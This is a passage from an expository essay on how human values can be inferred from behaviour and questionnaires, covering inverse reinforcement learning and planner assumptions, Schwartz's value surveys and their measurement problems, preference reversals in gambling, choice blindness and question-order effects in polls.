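The usual reply is to assume that people mostly do what is best by their own standards. Most methods use one of three models of the planner, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022). In one, the person always acts optimally. In another, she maximizes her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. In the third, *Boltzmann rationality*, she makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more value are rarer. The probability of an act is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the act's value to her and β is a positive number that measures how reliably she picks the better option.

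If fresh cake is worth 1 to her, going without is worth 0 and β is 2, she will eat it on about 88 per cent of evenings. If both are worth 0, she will eat it on half of them. A reward of zero everywhere therefore no longer fits a woman who eats cake nearly every night. The possibility that she hates cake is also ruled out, because it would require a negative β.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the assumed model is right, a method based on the Boltzmann model or the varied-choice model will find a reward function that ranks all possible policies exactly as the true one does. The two reward functions may still differ in ways that don't affect the ranking. For example, one might add a point when the person enters the kitchen and take it back, with an adjustment for the delay, when she leaves.

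The normative assumption here is that people favour the acts they repeat. This is reasonable for a tennis player choosing where to serve, but much less so for a smoker who has tried to quit every January for ten years. Tversky, Kahneman and many others have found that people repeatedly err in the same direction, and under the Boltzmann model each repeated error counts as further evidence of a preference.

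### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of a human planner will be exactly right. Researchers can already detect differences between human data and data simulated with the standard models. The practical question is whether a small error in the planner model leads to a small error in the inferred reward function.

Some errors about how a person chooses are harmless. Suppose the woman chooses with a β of 4 and the researcher assumes 2. She picks the better option more reliably than he expected, so he infers rewards twice as large as her real ones, but they still rank her options correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that a method still works despite a mismatch exactly when the assumed planner would choose as the person does if it were given a harmlessly altered version of her rewards, such as one with every reward doubled.

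An error about patience is different, and it can change the advice a researcher gives. Suppose the cake gives her 1 unit of pleasure tonight and 1.5 units of toothache tomorrow, and she gives tomorrow half the weight of today. She compares 1 with 0.75 and eats the cake. A researcher who assumes she gives tomorrow nine tenths of the weight of today will conclude that the toothache is less than about 1.11 units, since otherwise she would not have eaten. If he then advises her using his own weighting, he will tell her to eat the cake. Had he known the true figure of 1.5, he would have compared 1 with 1.35 and told her not to. Someone must also make a further normative assumption about whether her impatience is a fault in her planner or part of what she wants.

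Skalse and Abate compare reward functions using a distance from 0 to 1, which is 0 exactly when both functions rank all policies the same way. They avoid the numerical difference because two functions with almost equal values can rank policies in opposite orders. They use the distance to study the effects of small changes in the observed behaviour and of wrong values for quantities such as patience. They conclude that very mild errors in the planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

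This could happen to someone who chooses two options about equally often. If she eats cake on 51 per cent of evenings and β is 1, cake is worth 0.04 more to her than going without. At 49 per cent, it is worth 0.04 less. A shift of two percentage points, which might come from a busy week, reverses the ranking. If we don't know β, we can't tell how much this reversal matters to her, because a woman who cares a great deal but chooses very erratically would produce the same percentages as one who is close to indifferent.

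### Learning biases from people whose goals are known

We could try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. If we know what some people want and watch what they do, we can work out how they get from wants to actions, then apply the result to people whose wants we don't know. For example, chess players want to win, so their blunders show how people plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a version that trains a model of the planner on examples and also starts by assuming that people are close to rational. Other researchers choose particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate their strength together with the person's preferences.

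This is a more defensible way to rule out the cake-hater. If people with known goals don't act perversely, we have some reason to think that the woman in the kitchen doesn't either. But we have to know those goals already. When a father leaves his queen undefended so that his six-year-old daughter can win at chess, we would record a blunder only if we wrongly assumed that he wanted to win. We also have to assume that the woman plans her evenings the way the chess players plan their moves. Both assumptions are normative, and Skalse and Abate found that the inference is sensitive to errors in assumptions like the second.

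### Using speech, feelings and the workings of the mind

Asking her would not settle the matter in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, although we would normally believe her if she said "I love cake". Speaking is one more thing she does, so the policy already includes it, and a perverse enough cake-hater would also say that she loves cake. To use her words as evidence, we must assume that she tells the truth when she is calm and has no reason to lie, and that what she says then expresses her reward function better than what she does at nine in the evening.

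That assumption is plausible, but we would still have to decide which of her answers to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are often blind to their own biases.

Feelings raise the same difficulty. Suppose she cries after eating the cake. Crying usually means that something has gone wrong, but people also cry at weddings, when nothing has. To treat her tears as evidence that the cake was bad for her, we need to assume that she is crying over a loss, and that the loss concerns the cake rather than, say, the memory of the person who used to bake it.

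We could also look at how a person arrives at her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only an unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to him, judge from his manner that he has the winning cards, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

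If the procedure in her head estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is *below* one half, she is after Bob. Inspecting the procedure could therefore separate explanations that her behaviour in the game can't. But we would have to assume that a certain pattern in her brain is an estimate of her chance of winning.

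People routinely judge that a friend eats too much cake for her own good, and other friends often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions that they could not have got from observing behaviour alone. A very general example is the philosophers' principle of charity, on which we interpret others as largely consistent and drawn to what is good. The friends' agreement shows that they share such assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct.

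### What researchers recover in practice

With suitable assumptions, researchers can infer much of what people value from their choices. Stanley and colleagues model an observer who starts with a range of guesses about how much another person cares about each player's payoff, and shifts towards the guesses that made each new choice likely. They first tested this model on 945 simulated pairs, each with a chooser whose preferences were programmed and an observer who tried to infer them. After 24 rounds, the observers' estimates of the choosers' altruism correlated at 0.89 with the true values. For the most erratic choosers, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.84.

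The observers had the right general model, because the choosers followed a noisy rule of the kind they assumed. An experiment in which 83 people predicted the choices of four programmed characters shows most clearly what happens when choosers don't follow the assumed rule. The "masochistic" character always gave up its own payoff. Stanley and colleagues describe it as placing a negative value on that payoff. It could equally be described as a selfish character who chooses perversely, like the cake-hater, and every prediction would be the same. Their model excludes that description because its choice rule always favours the option with the higher utility.

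In a further experiment, 73 students played with one another. They disliked being ahead of the other player more than being behind, but as observers they had expected each other to dislike being behind more. Nobody had programmed these preferences, so the estimates can't be checked against an independent record.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates the planner as well as the preferences, though in language models and not in people. Three models played games about sharing money and protecting a common resource, with written instructions on how much to care about their own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The method allowed for several faults, including short-sighted planning, random lapses and a tendency to repeat the previous move, a modest version of the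 creature of habit. The estimated preferences correlated with the instructed ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Allowing for the faults also improved predictions of choices that the researchers had held back.

The method works as well as it does partly because it excludes some difficult cases. The sizes of the main preference weights must add up to one, which rules out a player who wants nothing. The method also rules out perverse players, and it starts with a bias towards explanations in which the player plans well. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and planning together does not separate them uniquely. When they told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the assumed planner may have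 suited that game less well.

Some things a person might value are easier to infer from behaviour than others. Starace and Soule (2025) also studied artificial agents in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*. They had a language model play characters who explored a small world and met other travellers, guards and prisoners. Each character had one of four goals, such as gathering wealth or staying safe, and one of nine "belief systems" from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The researchers then trained other programs on labelled examples to identify a character's goal and belief system from its behaviour.

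The programs identified the goal in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, but the best program identified the belief system in only 34 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. That rate ranged from 23 per cent for lawful neutral characters to 59 per cent for chaotic evil ones. Starace and Soule explain that a character who robs and betrays people stands out, while one who helps a stranger may be acting from compassion, duty or a wish for something in return. When they redesigned the world to raise the share of squares that tested the characters' values from 30 to 81 per cent, the accuracy of an earlier type of program rose only from 19 to 23 per cent. They leave open whether better programs could do more.

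The conditions favoured this method of learning from agents whose goals are known, because the researchers had assigned the labels themselves and had discarded games in which a character strayed too far from its role. When they applied the same programs to characters played by three other language models, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent for goals and to between 11 and 22 per cent for belief systems. With one of these models, the belief-system program labelled nearly every character lawful good.

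## Questionnaires that measure values

Starace and Soule's programs could seldom determine what kind of person a character was from the help it gave to strangers. Psychologists try to avoid this problem by asking people what matters to them and turning the answers into numbers. When the American psychologist Louis Thurstone said he could measure attitudes, some of his colleagues were dismayed because they were sure he would capture only trivial things. In his 1952 talk *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone explained how to measure something that has no physical scale.

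### Measuring by comparing pairs

Thurstone avoided asking people how good or bad a thing is, because some people use superlatives much more freely than others. He preferred to show them two things at a time and ask which was better or worse. In several experiments, he gave people pairs of offences and asked which in each pair was more serious.

Thurstone assumed that the apparent seriousness of an offence varies from one judgement to the next, following a bell-shaped normal curve around a typical level. The closer the typical levels of two offences are, the more often people's judgements of which is more serious will differ. We can therefore estimate how far apart the levels are from the share of judgements that rank one offence above the other.

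Suppose people judge theft worse than gambling 84 per cent of the time, and gambling worse than truancy 69 per cent of the time. On a normal curve, these percentages correspond to distances of 1 and 0.5 standard deviations. If the spread is the same for every pair, theft should lie 1.5 standard deviations above truancy, and people should judge theft worse than truancy about 93 per cent of the time. If they did so only 80 per cent of the time, the model would be wrong. A ranking alone gives no such prediction, and Thurstone insisted on the difference between measurement and rank order.

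The method needs some disagreement. If everyone always judges murder worse than truancy, we learn their order but not how far apart they are, unless other offences lie between them.

Thurstone used the method to study the effect of a film about a gambler's life. High school students compared the offences a day or two before they saw the film, a few days afterwards, and about six months later. They considered gambling a much more serious offence after the film. In many experiments of this kind, only half of a film's effect had worn off after six months. The students made value judgements, and Thurstone used these to attribute values to the students.

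### Ten values in a circle

Comparing every pair in a list of 21 items takes 210 judgements, so most psychologists who study values ask for ratings instead. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz recommended a rating scale for the European Social Survey, which regularly interviews people across Europe. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives.

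He wanted the goals to be abstract because answers about particular policies change with the news. In a well-known four-item test of "materialism", for example, the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially when researchers replaced an item about fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs. More people counted as materialists with the jobs item when unemployment was high, and with the prices item when inflation was high.

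Schwartz derived ten values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and disrupt the group. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last value is next to the first. The final column gives each value's correlation with age among 5,867 Italians.

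| Value | What the person aims at | Broader group | Correlation with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change | −0.16 |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Openness to change | −0.29 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Shared by the groups on either side | −0.35 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement | −0.24 |
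| Power | Status and control over people or resources | Self-enhancement | −0.07 |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation | 0.24 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Conservation | 0.23 |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation | 0.26 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence | 0.14 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | 0.13 |

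Neighbouring values are compatible because a person can often pursue both with the same action. For example, someone who works for personal success may also gain authority over others. Opposite values conflict, so a person who is always looking for novelty will find it hard to preserve old customs.

The theory therefore predicts that the ten values' correlations with anything else a researcher measures will fall steadily in both directions around the circle, from the value with the highest correlation to the value with the lowest. Age fits this prediction closely. Its correlation is highest with tradition and lowest with hedonism, and the correlations fall along both sides of the circle with a trivial exception at conformity and security.

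### Two questionnaires

In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 57 items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for something opposed to their values to 7 for something of supreme importance. One item is social justice, explained as putting injustices right and caring for the weak. Respondents first pick the items that matter most and least to them, then rate the rest relative to these.

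People with little schooling found this survey difficult, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. One portrait describes a woman who enjoys having original ideas and doing things in her own way. A respondent who says this woman is very much like them gets a high score for self-direction, without being asked about values directly. Schwartz simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

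### What a person's average rating contains

When people rate values, some call nearly everything important, which is the problem Thurstone tried to avoid. GESIS, a German social science institute, advises researchers to correct for this by "centring" the scores, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. As a simplified example, Ines and Tom have rated only four values, from 1 to 6.

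| Value | Ines, raw | Tom, raw | Ines, centred | Tom, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Power | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Their raw ratings differ by two points on every value, but their centred scores are identical. Schwartz recommends this correction because he thinks people act on trade-offs between values. When Ines has to choose between helping a friend and getting a promotion, how much she values benevolence relative to power matters, not how high she rates both.

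Centring the scores removes the two-point difference between Ines and Tom. Ines may just use the top of the scale more than Tom does, but she may also care more about all four things. Centred scores can't show this, because each person's scores add up to zero and so can't all be high.

In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) argue that researchers have been too quick to discard a person's average rating across all values. They analysed the answers of 54,673 people in 29 European countries. People's average ratings correlated at 0.22 with a sense of direction in life and at 0.21 with optimism about the future. Centring, which subtracts a person's average from each of their ratings, reduced the correlation between benevolence and a sense of direction from 0.19 to 0.04. Borg and Bardi suggest that the average partly reflects how far values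 guide a person's life in general.

Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, so they rate every value highly and also agree that they are optimistic. The average value rating correlated less with religiousness (0.11) and with how often people met friends (0.09), which fits either explanation. To decide between them, we would need evidence from something other than a rating scale that values guide people's lives.

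### Evidence that the scores mean something

Schwartz reports that the ten values and their circular order appeared in analyses of 64,271 respondents in 210 samples from 67 countries. For each analysis, researchers plot the items on a flat map, with more highly correlated items closer together, and check whether the items for each value fall in the expected region. About half of the samples were of university students, and only 16 represented a whole nation or region.

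The scores are fairly stable over short periods. When Israeli students answered the portraits again after two weeks, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. Among German students, after six weeks, they ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. Scores from the two questionnaires also correlate moderately well. When Israeli students completed both, the correlation between the two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation.

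People could give stable answers without acting on them, so Schwartz also compared the answers with what people do. Israeli students of economics and business rated power 3.54 on average, while humanities students rated it 2.66. The groups were small (47 and 36 students), and studying economics may itself change what a student values. In a South African sample of 3,210 people, those who valued tradition more tended to drink less alcohol, and those who valued hedonism more tended to drink more. But the correlations were only −0.18 and 0.12, and the stronger one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in drinking.

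O'Siochru, Blinkhorn and Lundie question the assumption that a valid measure of values must predict behaviour, and argue that researchers should also consider social norms. If everyone in a village goes to church because the neighbours would talk otherwise, we can learn little from attendance about who values tradition. We can learn more in a city where nobody notices who goes, because most churchgoers there will value tradition.

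Researchers could use this argument to explain away any weak correlation by naming a norm after seeing the results. The argument is more convincing when they use it to predict which correlations will be weak. Anat Bardi and Schwartz found in 2003 that values such as conformity and benevolence, which most groups expect their members to act on, correlated only weakly with the matching behaviour, while stimulation and tradition correlated strongly.

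Thurstone went further and called it an error to use behaviour to validate an attitude scale. His example was a study of the American prohibition of alcohol in which people's answers agreed fairly well with their conduct. He pointed out that a man may say and do what others expect while privately feeling something else, so both his words and his acts mislead. To learn his real attitude, friends would have to ask him when he felt free to speak. Thurstone could be right on the layer-account of valuing, but on the surface-account a man does not value something if he never acts, feels or deliberates as if he did, even if he tells his friends that he values it.

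Thurstone used several hundred men's ratings of forty foods to predict what share of them would pick each dish from various menus, and nearly all of his 56 predictions were within four percentage points of the actual share. But he was predicting the choices of a group, where individual quirks cancel out, and the men had rated the same foods they then chose between. Someone using a benevolence score to predict whether Ines will visit her aunt on Sunday has neither advantage.

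### Comparing countries

Suppose that people in one country average 4.6 on security and people in another average 4.2. Before we conclude that the first group values security more, we have to establish that three conditions hold. The security items must belong together in both countries. A given increase in how much someone values security must raise her answers by the same amount in both. People who value security equally must give the same answers in both. Celsius and kelvin thermometers meet the second condition but not the third, because a rise of one degree is the same on both but their zeros are different.

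Even the first condition often holds only roughly. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) reports that researchers could tell all ten values apart in 30 per cent of 49 samples with the Schwartz Value Survey, 44 per cent of 97 samples with a 40-item version of the portraits, and 79 per cent of samples with the 21-item version. The samples for the 21-item version, however, were large and came from relatively rich countries. The percentages are higher if we also count samples in which one pair of neighbouring values had merged, so the general order of the circle is more reliable than the boundaries between the ten values.

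Even when a survey covers only one country, some scores combine different values. The power items, for example, cover both wealth and authority, although a person can want money without wanting to give orders. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, a working paper that re-tests the portraits, warns that many studies may have relied on contaminated scores of this kind.

In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested the European scale in 20 countries and found that it met the second condition but not the third. Researchers can therefore ask whether security matters more to the old than to the young in both Spain and Sweden, but they can't safely compare the Spanish average with the Swedish one. Careful translation doesn't remove the problem. Schwartz has bilinguals translate his other questionnaires into the new language and back into English, and he comments on about half of the items,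 usually over three rounds. But even when the translation is accurate, people in one country may choose "very much like me" more readily than people in another.

Witte and colleagues (2020), in *Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, also object to country averages, because averaging discards the pattern of each person's priorities. In Schwartz's theory, that pattern is two-dimensional and follows the circle. If half of a country puts universalism first and power last, and the other half does the reverse, both values average out to middling importance, though nobody in the country rates either that way.

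People may also judge themselves against their neighbours. A woman who keeps most of the old customs in a village where everyone else keeps all of them may call herself untraditional. If she moved to a city and kept the same customs, she might call herself traditional. Steven Heine and colleagues studied this "reference-group effect" in 2002. People who knew both regions well agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but the usual rating scales did not show this. The expected difference became larger when the researchers told people which group to compare themselves with.

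### People who think their values better than average

In *On being better than average in values*, Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) studied what people think of those around them by having participants fill in a values questionnaire once for themselves and once for other people. The participants came from online panels in the United States, China and Malaysia, and from an Israeli university. A second American panel rated other people ten weeks after rating themselves.

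In the first American sample, people rated benevolence at 5.06 for themselves and 4.54 for others, and power at 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for others. If these 361 people resembled the Americans they were describing, the ratings can't all be accurate, because the averages for themselves and others should match. The Chinese sample showed smaller differences in the same directions. Malaysians rated benevolence almost equally for themselves and others, at 4.81 and 4.80, but they also thought others cared more about power than they did themselves.

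Elster and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, in which they divided each sample into thirds by how highly people rated a value. The top third usually thought that the value mattered more to them than to others, and the bottom third often thought that it mattered less. People in the top third for stimulation, for example, do rate it more highly than most, so this pattern doesn't by itself show a bias. The result for power is harder to explain without a bias, because in every sample even the third who cared most about power thought that others cared about it at least as much.

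We still don't know whether people misjudge others' values or flatter themselves when rating their own. Elster and colleagues think that people describe their own values sincerely and misjudge those of strangers. *Strangers in a Strange Land* (Sanderson, Prentice and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research which found that British people overestimated how self-interested their compatriots were. But that research relied on the compatriots' ratings of themselves, so it would have found the same gap if everyone had flattered themselves. Schwartz reports studies in Finland and Israel which found that people who like to present themselves favourably do not rate values as more important than other people do. Ratings by friends and relatives provide another check on self-ratings.

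### Whether values are quantities

To average someone's answers, we have to treat the grades on the scale as equally spaced. Suppose one respondent gives two security items a 1 and a 6, while another gives both a 3. Their averages are 3.5 and 3, so the first seems to value security more. But if only the order of the six grades matters, we could as well number them 1, 2, 4, 5, 5.5 and 6. The first respondent would still average 3.5, but the second would average 4 and seem to value security more.

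The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that other psychologists assume the attributes they measure are quantities without investigating whether this is true. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, as we can confirm by laying rods end to end. Whether the importance of a value also adds up, or can only be ranked, is a question of fact. Michell thinks psychologists began to overlook this question when they adopted S. S. Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals according to a rule, since any scoring procedure meets that definition. If Michell is right, we can't even say that Ines and Tom have identical priorities, because her step from 6 to 5 may be larger than his step from 4 to 3.

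Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that psychometricians, who develop the theory of psychological tests, do investigate indirectly whether an attribute is a quantity. Their models assume that the chance of a given answer depends on how far a person's level of the attribute is above or below the level an item requires. If people's answers don't fit the patterns the models predict, that counts against the assumption that the attribute is a quantity. Thurstone's check on theft and truancy works similarly, because it would fail if the distances did not add up.

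Michell answered that the distances in such models come from assumptions about how people's errors are distributed. In Thurstone's method, for example, if judges never wavered or disagreed, their answers would give us only a ranking. A good fit therefore supports only the combined claim that there is a quantity to measure and that errors follow a bell curve.

Thurstone looked for a way to add values together, much as lengths add when rods are laid end to end. He asked several hundred people whether they would rather receive two birthday presents together or a third one alone. If the pair is worth exactly as much as the third present, the values of the two must add up to the value of the third, which fixes the zero point of the scale. Researchers cannot offer people benevolence and security together in the same way. Michell's objection therefore does less damage to claims about which values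 go together than to claims about how much more one person values something than another does.

### What the designer put in

Respondents can only rate the goals on the list. Schwartz compiled his list from earlier theories, questionnaires in different cultures, and religious and philosophical writing. To find out whether he had missed anything, researchers in 18 countries added items that mattered in their own cultures. Schwartz reports in *Basic Human Values* that the new items correlated as expected with the existing values his team had assigned them to, and that no further basic value emerged.

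But an item can correlate with the nearest of the ten values and still express something that none of them captures. Schwartz lists neither health nor privacy among the single values under the ten. The man who smokes a pipe out of loyalty to his father might score highly on tradition, as would someone who keeps a religious fast, and we could not tell from the score what he was loyal to.

Schwartz also chose the items for the European scale partly because they had grouped together as expected in earlier studies. This is normal practice and makes the scores more dependable, but it means that later studies confirm the circle with items that had already helped to produce it. Borg and Bardi found that centred ratings fit a perfect circle better than raw ones, so centring also contributes to the result. Schwartz now describes the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values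 as they find useful, which makes the number ten a matter of convenience. His latest questionnaire distinguishes nineteen.

Respondents could do more to decide how things are compared. Thurstone praised a method in which they see three things, such as patches of colour, and pick the odd one out. Someone still has to choose the three things, but the researcher doesn't tell respondents which qualities to compare, and works out from their choices which differences they noticed.

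In an interview with The Psychologist, a British magazine, Schwartz said that he most values freedom of thought and warm relationships, which correspond to two of the values that rank highest in his surveys, and that this makes him like most people. As the designer, he also named the results, and the names of two of the broader groups, self-transcendence and self-enhancement, make the first sound nobler than the second. If people think others are lower on self-transcendence and higher on self-enhancement, Elster and colleagues describe them as thinking that others have "less moral values". Correlations between people's ratings can't establish that caring about everyone's welfare is morally better than caring about status. That is a value judgement, though many readers will agree with it.

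## Experiments in which the way of asking changes the answer

When psychologists have asked people about the same preference in two different forms, the answers have often conflicted. People who fill in a values questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, usually get similar scores, but they answer the same questions in the same form both times.

### One student and two bets

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people which of two bets they would rather play, and later asked them to price each bet separately. One college student considered the two bets below, played for points that would later be converted to money.

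| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 35 in 36 | 11 in 36 |
| Points if he wins | 400 | 1,600 |
| Points he pays if he loses | 100 | 150 |
| Average result | 386 | 385 |
| Times he chose it | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| His final price | 400 | 550 |

A player's price for a bet was the smallest number of points he said he would accept to give it up. A roulette wheel then set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he received the offer, and otherwise he played the bet. He does best by naming what the bet is worth to him. If it is worth 400 points to him but he asks for 550, an offer of 500 will leave him with a bet he values less.

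One participant preferred to play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, Lichtenstein shows him how this could lose him points. She sells him the long shot for 550 points, his own price. He would rather have the safe bet, so she gives him that in exchange for the long shot. She then buys the safe bet from him for 401 points, one more than he asked. He now has neither bet and has lost 149 points, and she could repeat the trades.

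The student laughed and saw the point, but he had trouble deciding what to change. To remove the conflict, he would have to price the long shot below 400, which he said he could do "just to make myself look rational". But he would not have sold it for that, nor would he have been happier playing it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The student reasoned much like this. He had about a one-in-three chance of winning 1,600 points, so he asked for about a third of 1,600 and ignored what he might lose. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly.

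### Whether carelessness could explain it

In the first of three experiments, 173 students chose between paired imaginary bets and named a price for each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The answers across all the pairs were as follows.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% (*a*) | 42.5% (*b*) |
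| Chose the long shot | 3.1% (*c*) | 45.9% (*d*) |

Lichtenstein and Slovic asked whether random mistakes could produce these figures. In their model, people truly prefer the safe bet in a share *p* of cases but sometimes report the opposite by mistake, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The two error rates cancel out of the calculation, and *p*(1 − *p*) must equal (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*), which is about 0.295. But *p*(1 − *p*) can never exceed 0.25, so no values of *p* and the error rates fit the data. The model comes closest at *p* = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but one was nearly fourteen times as common as the other.

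The calculation assumes that a slip is equally likely whichever bet a person prefers. That may be wrong, because a careless price for the long shot could be anything up to 1,600 points, while hardly anyone would price the safe bet above 400. Careless pricing could therefore produce reversals mostly in one direction even if everyone had a definite preference.

The results of a second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, are harder to explain as clumsiness. The more a person could lose on the long shot compared with the safe bet, the more students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82 across the pairs), but these losses made no difference to the prices. The ratio between the two prizes affected the prices but had almost no correlation with the choices (−0.03). The students seem to have attended to different features of the bets when choosing than when pricing.

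### Economists and casino players

Economists had good reason to hope that the effect would go away, because if people's preferences depend on whether they choose or name a price, utility theory has no single ranking to describe. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid some participants according to their decisions and varied the procedure in other ways. Collins and James (2015) describe the reversals as robust to these variations. Reversals were more common among the participants who played for money, though economists have since questioned the measure used in that comparison.

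By then Lichtenstein and Slovic had taken the bets to a casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and people played with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes 44 players who completed at least one game, including seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. The largest loss was $82.75. When players had chosen the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the long shot higher 81 per cent of the time.

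Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, explains that the reversals seem to imply either that people's preferences are circular or that they depend on the procedure a researcher uses to find them. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations by adding a sure sum between the two prices, which might be 450 points in the student's case. If he would take the long shot over 450 points, 450 points over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot, his preferences are circular. If he would rather have 450 points than the long shot, his price of 550 was too high by the standard of his own choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to circular preferences and about two thirds to overpriced long shots.

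### Moral opinions reversed by a slip of paper

People might answer more steadily about things that matter to them than about two unfamiliar bets. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a magic trick. They asked people walking through a park in Sweden to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half of the 160 participants rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether the state should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

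Participants filled in a questionnaire on a clipboard. When they folded the first page over the back, a slip of paper with some of the statements stuck to the board and came off, exposing the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed in place. A participant who had strongly agreed that the state should be *forbidden* to monitor e-mail would then find that rating beside the claim that it should be *permitted* to. The researchers asked participants to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

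Participants noticed 47 per cent of the reversals, including those where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the explanations. Counting only unanimous judgements, 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. This failure to notice a switched choice is called *choice blindness*.

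People were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating was extreme, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than others.

A participant who defends the new statement may be wrong about what she thinks, or she may have come to believe it. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, mention earlier studies in which people came to like a swapped-in option more within seconds. She may also have noticed that something was wrong and decided not to argue with the researcher.

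### What later experiments found

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar experiment online before the 2015 Argentine presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants did not ask to change 55 per cent of the 4,848 switched answers. This rate is not directly comparable with the Swedish one, because the switch was much milder and moved each answer only just past the middle of the scale.

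Even people who let a switched answer stand were less confident in it, with an average confidence of 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for comparable unswitched answers. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that people can detect a switch without being aware of it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that participants' pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they reported the switch. The researchers suspect that many people detect the switch but hesitate to say so. If they are right, the Swedish figures overstate how easily people lose track of their opinions. However, a polite participant who argues at length for a view she rejects still gives the researcher misleading evidence about her values.

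In three studies in *I once was blind*, by McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), the method also altered the religious beliefs and attitudes that people reported.

### The order of questions in a poll

The order of questions in a poll can change the answers. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from abroad come in and send home the news as they saw it. Thirty-seven per cent said yes when this question came first, compared with 73 per cent when it followed a question about whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters in. People evidently found it awkward to refuse Communist reporters the access they had just requested for American ones.

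Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. When the question about Communist reporters came first, 55 per cent said yes to it, and when it came second, 75 per cent did. The first figure had risen by 18 points in 32 years and the second by two. Feelings about Communists may have softened while the commitment to equal treatment stayed about the same. If so, asking the other question first reminded people that they already valued equal treatment, and that order measured this value more consistently, even though it looks more manipulated.

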